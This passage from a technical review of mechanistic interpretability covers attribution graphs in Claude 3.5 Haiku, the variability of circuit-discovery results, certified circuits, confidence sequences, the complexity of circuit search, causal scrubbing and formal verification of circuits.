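The resulting attribution graph connects the words of the prompt, the active features and the error vectors to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

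$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature Q and 40% from an error vector. Q gets 75% of its input from feature P and 25% from another error vector, and P gets all of its input from a word in the prompt. P's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt, is also 0.45. The completeness score is less strict and counts the part of each important node's input that comes from features or words.

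By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87. The calculation ignores signs, so influence measures how strongly a feature is involved, but not whether it helps or hinders the answer.

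Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, often because individual features are more specific than the concept they have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none worked in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another automatic method to reduce the manual work.

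### Tests in the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the original activations of a group of features by −1, and sometimes by a more negative number. They calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and run the later layers normally.

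In this test, if feature A feeds directly into feature B within the chosen range of layers, suppressing A must change B as the graph predicts, because the experiment uses the same linear connection as the graph. The informative results are further downstream, where B should affect a third feature or the output. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so the size of an effect is less informative than its direction.

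In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. They also made the same small change in the local replacement and the original model, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers, so short chains in a graph have better support than long ones.

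### Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin", and a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the graph let them predict a specific new answer rather than just the loss of the old one.

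They also found signs of planning in rhymed poems. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Changing these features at the line break altered the next line's final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Such features appeared in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

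Addition shows how accurately a graph can predict details. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

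Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. They labelled and grouped the features before running the interventions, which makes the tests more convincing, but because they selected the examples, the results cannot show how common these mechanisms are.

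The failures have several causes. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error vectors, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which is a problem when the model answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. The most general gap is attention, because the method freezes attention patterns and so cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

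### Adding attention to the graph

Consider the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that the information came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention itself by writing the residual streams at both positions as sums of features. A head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ then becomes a sum over pairs:

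$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With 200 active features at each position, one score has 40,000 pairs of features, so researchers look only at the largest terms.

In the "Sally" example, important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing these features in the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads stopped it from repeating "Sally". Freezing the other heads' attention patterns reduced the number of heads needed by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. On a multiple-choice question, moving a "correct answer" feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice.

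This extension is less exact than the original method. The number of paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place autoencoder features at every layer to break up the paths. Effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and the edges become local approximations again. The sum also accounts for a score before the softmax, but a head's final attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions.

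*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The modified model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. The modified model is easier to study, but the original GPT-2 may use different mechanisms.

### Open tools and other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, lists support for Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with Qwen3-4B added later. The software still has to limit the calculation on long prompts. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph so that it fits in memory.

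By 2026, researchers had extended the software and applied the method to more types of models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It freezes the same parts as the language-model version does, for one prompt and one denoising step.

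### Whether the replacement computes as the model does

A transcoder could predict every MLP output perfectly on its training data and still use a different mechanism from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders that write only to their own layer produce a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version replaces this chain with features in the first layer that write directly to many later layers. It also leaves out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

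The usual scores do not reveal this problem. On one example prompt, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the single-layer graph, while their completeness scores were similar (0.80 and 0.78). Both scores also improved as the dictionaries grew. But in tests that made the same change in the original and replacement models, replacement models with larger dictionaries matched the original slightly less well. A graph can therefore contain fewer unexplained errors without describing the mechanism more accurately.

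Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Its cross-layer transcoders recovered interesting structure with limited human guidance, but the results hinted that sparse replacements may divide a computation differently than the original model does.

Using the model's own neurons would avoid the replacement error. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features on both interpretability and reconstruction, but they expect graphs of raw neurons to still be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too. If so, getting a small circuit is not enough reason to train a replacement, and the case for transcoders depends more on whether their features are easier to understand.

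## How much the answer changes with data and settings

A circuit search can return a different circuit if the prompts, the cut-off or the replacement values change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and measures how much it varies.

### Sources of variation

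Some of the variation is real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Gradient estimates add noise, and with edge attribution patching the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

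Averaging an edge's score over $n$ prompts divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. If the scores have a mean of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.100, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.010. This is enough to distinguish the edge from one with a mean of 0.200, but not from one with a mean of 0.105.

Because of the cut-off, small differences in score can then produce different circuits. Suppose only one of the two close edges can stay. If their scores are independent and equally noisy, the weaker edge scores higher in about 36% of samples. Halving the standard deviation only lowers this to 24%. The strongest edges therefore tend to recur across samples, while chance partly determines which edges near the cut-off are included.

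### Overlap between repeated circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of ten edges that share seven have 13 different edges between them, so their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54.

To measure sampling variation, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original with replacement, so a prompt could appear several times or not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each dataset. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.561. The table gives the overlap for each combination, followed by the proportion of prompts on which the circuits' answers differed from the full model's.

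| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in the larger models. Their evidence comes mainly from IOI, because GPT-2 small's perfect overlap on subject-verb agreement seems to come from circuits with only one edge. Many of the Llama circuits also fail to reproduce the model's answers, so their low overlap may be due more to an unsuccessful search than to the model.

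Circuits overlapped more across newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts, at about 0.8, than across bootstrap samples. This is surprising, since bootstrap samples reuse many of the same prompts. But the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the model on 15% of prompts with newly generated datasets, compared with 66% under the bootstrap.

Settings can matter even more than data. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations with the median circuit, which had 28 edges. Changing both the replacement values and the way scores were combined across prompts gave a ten-edge circuit that shared only three of the two circuits' 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Size explains part of this low overlap, since even a ten-edge circuit entirely inside the median one would score only 0.36. Changing just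 the replacement values gave a 16-edge circuit that lay entirely inside the median one, an overlap of 16/28, or 0.571. All three circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so this measure gives little reason to prefer one of them.

The variation has limits, however. When the team varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

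### Different edges with the same function

Makou and colleagues found in repeated runs of ACDC that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable. Those runs were part of a larger experiment, published in June 2026, that used their copying task. In this task, the opening words of a random series appear again, and the model must give the word that followed them the first time. The team drew the words from four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, and also from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

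In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had 0.366. In the smallest model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763. Word frequency therefore had a measurable but small effect on which edges ACDC chose. Most of the difference between circuits also appeared between samples from the same band.

The circuits were much more alike in performance. A circuit found on one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Edges found in only one condition also helped with the words in other conditions. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions, and this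 gain was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own condition.

Circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

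In a control experiment, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by direct ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference in these models, which makes the negative result more convincing. The tests would not detect specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component, because the circuits consist of whole edges.

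### Variants of the same task

Changing the form of a task is a stronger test than changing how common its words are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested each circuit on other variants of its task. The table shows the number of pairs of variants, grouped by whether their circuits remained faithful when swapped.

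| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means recalling which object a prompt placed in which box. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred to the other variant are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. When only one circuit transfers, the result is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap.

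Some failures could also come from variation in the search. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness dropped by more than the random variation they measured by resampling the test prompts. They did not include the variation from rerunning the search on other prompts.

The paper's other experiment shows that a faithful circuit can hide a mixture of mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding had 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). Almost all its edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

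Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts before the search and finding a circuit for each group. Their method clusters prompts by which edges receive high attribution scores, and it completely separated prompts from different tasks. In seven pairs of variants, neither circuit transferred to the other variant. Clustering produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants for four of these pairs, while random grouping showed a boundary between variants for two. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. To separate variants of one task, the researchers also had to specify the number of groups.

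All three studies imply that one search on one dataset is too little evidence to call the result *the* circuit for a task. They also show that edge overlap doesn't reliably indicate whether mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits that did the same job, while in Rai and colleagues' experiment the median overlap was almost the same for pairs with one-way transfer (0.55) and two-way transfer (0.54). The two studies agree on copying, since sequence completion is similar to copying and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. They probably reached different conclusions about other tasks because they varied different things.

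### Bootstrap reports and hypothesis tests

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. This standard measures how similar the lists of edges are across searches, not whether they are correct or complete. A one-edge circuit can have perfect overlap, while the circuits for the copying task fall below the minimum despite working almost equally well on new samples. Researchers can also use the repeated searches to keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

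Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead test a circuit that a researcher has already chosen. They define three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about equally often.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
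- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The handmade IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed every test. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

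The tests limit the chance of wrongly rejecting a circuit to 5%, but not the chance of wrongly accepting one. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes if the data do not show a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores much higher than the model on half the prompts and much lower on the other half would pass.

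### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search itself. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on the remaining prompts and record which components or edges it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep those selected in more than a proportion $\tau$ of runs, after allowing for sampling error.

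The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For IOI in GPT-2 small, $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.90$ give a radius of nine edits. When EAP-IG was used for the search, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ for each result, which gives their method an advantage.

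The paper states that the certified circuit cannot change within the radius, but its proof shows only that an edge selected in most runs will still be selected in most runs after the edits. Nine edits can lower an edge's selection rate by up to $1 - 0.95^9 = 0.37$. An edge selected in 91% of runs could therefore fall to 54%, which is still a majority but too low for the edge to stay in the certified circuit.

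The largest radii also come from very small samples. For Greater-Than, a radius of 59 edits on 100 prompts required $p = 0.99$. Each run then used one prompt on average, and the deletion rule would leave none in 37% of runs. This helps explain why the guarantee can hold after changes to more than half the dataset. In the main results for image classifiers, the radius was one edit.

The certificate concerns changes to the dataset used for the search, whereas *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees about how a circuit behaves over continuous ranges of inputs.

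### Confidence bounds during sampling

Researchers often look at their results while still running interventions and stop when the evidence seems sufficient. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, published in July 2026. The researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. If $\theta$ is the average score over them, on a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of intervals $C_n$ satisfies

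$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta$$

In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ samples extends a distance $b_n$ on either side of the observed average:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of error is at most $\delta$ however often the researcher checks the results. With 95% confidence and 2,000 samples, the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the corresponding fixed-sample interval. A more complex version narrows the interval when scores vary little, and on IOI it reduced the margin to about ±0.005.

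The researcher can also sample suspected failures more often without biasing the average, as long as an intervention sampled twice as often as planned counts half as much. This helps find failures but can slow certification. In one test on a compressed image classifier, it raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131.

Asiaee applied the method to five sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the clean behaviour on IOI each set restored in a corrupted run. The method certified that all five sets restored at least 95% on average, using between 357 and 1,545 samples for each. The certificate therefore cannot identify one of them as the IOI circuit.

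The result also applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. The same compressed image classifier agreed with the original network in 99% of tests when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee describes the method as solving the estimation problem, which leaves open whether the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure.

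## What can be identified, and at what computational cost

An effect is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If a researcher had no estimation or sampling error and enough computing power to patch every combination of components, the effect of each patch would be identified for a given choice of prompts, components, replacement values and output metric.

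An explanation of a behaviour, meaning a set of components and an account of what they compute, is harder to identify because several accounts may fit the complete list of exact effects. More prompts would reduce the variation between repeated searches, but they cannot distinguish two accounts that predict the same output on every prompt.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are either 0 or 1, and six components:

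$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$.

Removing a component here means setting it to zero. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 give the right output on every input. Five of these contain no smaller circuit that also works: $v_1$ alone and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. These five are all perfectly faithful, but they don't all use the same algorithm. $v_1$ alone copies $x_2$, while the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, in which $x_1$ cancels out.

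*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in trained networks. The researchers trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which let them list and test all the candidate explanations. They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Several algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network, and one algorithm could align with several subspaces of the network's activations. Flexible nonlinear maps between an algorithm and a network can make almost any algorithm fit, but they are not the only cause of the problem, because finding a circuit involves no such map.

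One cause is that a network never produces most combinations of its components' values. In the toy network, for example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a related result about the inputs a system needs to make the same decisions. There is exactly one smallest set of inputs that determines the decision if every combination of input values can occur, but there may be several if some combinations never occur. For instance, when two inputs are always equal, either can replace the other.

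The same reasoning applies to the toy network's components. If a researcher could set each one independently to any value it normally takes, the output would depend on all of $v_1$ to $v_5$, and those five would be the only smallest set. A wider range of interventions therefore makes the answer unique but the explanation larger, because it includes components that cancel in every normal run.

Allowing some error can make the smallest circuit ambiguous again. Suppose the output is the sum of three components, each 0 or 1, and a circuit may be wrong by at most 1. Any two of the components are then enough, so there are three smallest circuits, even if every combination of values can occur.

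Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the pragmatic view that correct predictions and successful interventions may be enough. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, take a similar position and classify circuits by what a researcher can do with them.

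How well this reply works depends on how the explanation will be used. In the toy network, the explanation "$v_1$ copies $x_2$" predicts the output on every input. It also suggests that changing $v_2$ would be harmless, but flipping $v_2$ in the full network flips the output. Any of the five smallest circuits is enough for predicting answers, but editing the network requires an explanation that also accounts for the components that cancel.

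### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find a circuit in a multilayer perceptron grows with the size of the network, with neurons as the components. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer neurons. In the toy network, the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is a minimal circuit, but the only minimum circuit is $v_1$ alone.

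The table shows some of their results. The NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones in which a proposed answer is quick to check, even though finding one may be slow.

| Task | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
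| Find a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that produces another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Open |

Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all possible inputs is itself a difficult search. This raises the complexity of finding a circuit that works on every input to $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

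Even an approximately minimum circuit is hard to find. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage the researcher chooses. The problem remains hard in shallow networks. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so in a large network a researcher generally cannot determine how many alternatives a circuit has.

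The task in the table's last row is easy because it requires much less. The circuit only has to preserve the output and contain at least one neuron whose removal would change it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. To find one, the researcher lists the neurons and tests removing the first half. If the output stays the same, the next test removes more neurons, and if it changes, the next test removes fewer. Each test halves the remaining range, until removing the first $k$ neurons leaves the output unchanged but removing one more changes it. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, this would take only 32 tests.

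The resulting circuit may still contain almost the whole network. Testing the neurons with the lowest gradient scores first can make it smaller, but every neuron except the last one tested could be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, because it runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

These results leave open how difficult the search is in a trained network. A hardness proof shows that some networks are difficult to analyse, but those may be artificial networks built to encode a logic puzzle. Training might produce structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give inconsistent results. That evidence is indirect, since noisy scores or several equally good circuits would also make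 results inconsistent.

The proofs also require the circuit to match the network's output exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matches for future work. Many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the search for a circuit on known inputs into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be true. Existing software often solves large satisfiability problems quickly.

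Known structure can make a hard problem manageable, as Simas shows with a digit classifier. Checking whether a system can do without one input is generally intractable if the system is given as a compact logic circuit. The classifier was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions with one prediction each, so Simas could check all 4.3 billion combinations of its 16 inputs by comparing regions instead of running it on each combination. Eleven inputs were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed over all combinations. An explanation that is correct on a test set can therefore leave out inputs that are needed over the full range.

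### Causal scrubbing

Because an exhaustive search is rarely possible, another approach is to test one explanation as severely as possible. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation, introduced a test that replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. The researcher draws a graph of the hypothesised algorithm and matches each of its variables to a component of the model. The test then works backwards from the output:

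1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset.
2. For each relevant component that feeds into the output, draw a new input on which the matching variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into that component, using the new input as the reference.
4. Take the activations of all irrelevant components from random inputs.
5. Compute the output from these mixed activations, and average the result over many reference inputs.

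Suppose we hypothesize that one component records only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), causal scrubbing could replace this component's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should not affect the model's performance. An ordinary faithfulness test replaces only activations outside the circuit, but causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it.

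Redwood Research measured the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the model's prediction error:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers to different inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original on average.

They first tested a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks whether a closing bracket ever comes too early. The score was 88% when they specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when they specified it for all three.

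The last score looks better than it is. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 from always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced", the share of balanced strings in the data. The percentage is high because the model is very confident, so shuffling the answers raises the loss to about 4.4.

The test helped researchers improve a hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple hypothesis, that a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, recovered only 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis so that the head could match three consecutive tokens and receive information through more paths. The detailed report, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, acknowledges that the final hypotheses were not fully specific or fully understandable to people.

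Variengien, a co-author of the original IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit. With all MLPs left available, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. A stricter version, which also limited the paths through the MLPs, kept 22%. Variengien gives two likely reasons for the lower scores. Replacing activations with ones from random prompts does more damage than replacing them with averages, and causal scrubbing keeps only the specified paths between heads, whereas the original test kept every connection between them. The 50% figure is an average over 100 samples. The standard deviation is larger than the average, but the standard error is about six percentage points, so sampling noise does not explain the gap between 50% and 87%.

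Passing the causal scrubbing test does not show that a hypothesis is the only correct one. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which of them a component represents. A very general hypothesis also passes easily because it allows few replacements. At the extreme, a hypothesis that treats the whole model as one component is consistent with any mechanism. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix makes a similar point about replacing the model with a lookup table of its outputs, and describes the method as a check on a given explanation rather than a way to ensure that the explanation is mechanistic.

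*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs with known mechanisms. The method accepted true hypotheses, but it also accepted some false ones, because the replacements improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Leaving out components that suppress the right answer can similarly make an incomplete explanation look complete.

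The test can also take a lot of computation because it visits a component once for every path from that component to the output. If each of five layers in the hypothesis has four fully connected components, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, paths. In the worst case, the number of visits grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he did not really know what the scores meant. He said the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. This is close to the pragmatic reply about uniqueness, since several explanations could help with the same task.

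### Proofs over continuous ranges

Causal scrubbing uses only inputs from a dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the range, $f_G$ the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $\alpha$ the replacement values for everything outside it, the first guarantee is

$$|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

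A second guarantee applies to a fixed input and every replacement value that inputs in the range could produce. This addresses the objection that a circuit's score depends on the choice of replacement values, but only for values those inputs could produce.

To prove the first guarantee, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They use α,β-CROWN, which calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output for all inputs in a region. If the limits are too loose to prove or disprove the guarantee, the program divides the problem into smaller cases. The circuit search is greedy, like ACDC, but it removes a component only if the program can prove that the difference stays below $\delta$.

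The table compares this search with an ordinary one that tests only the original images. Every circuit in the "proof" columns has the guarantee. "Also robust" is the share of circuits from the ordinary search that also satisfy it.

| Task | Components in model | Ordinary search: time | Size | Also robust | Search with proof: time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position on a runway | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |
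| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |

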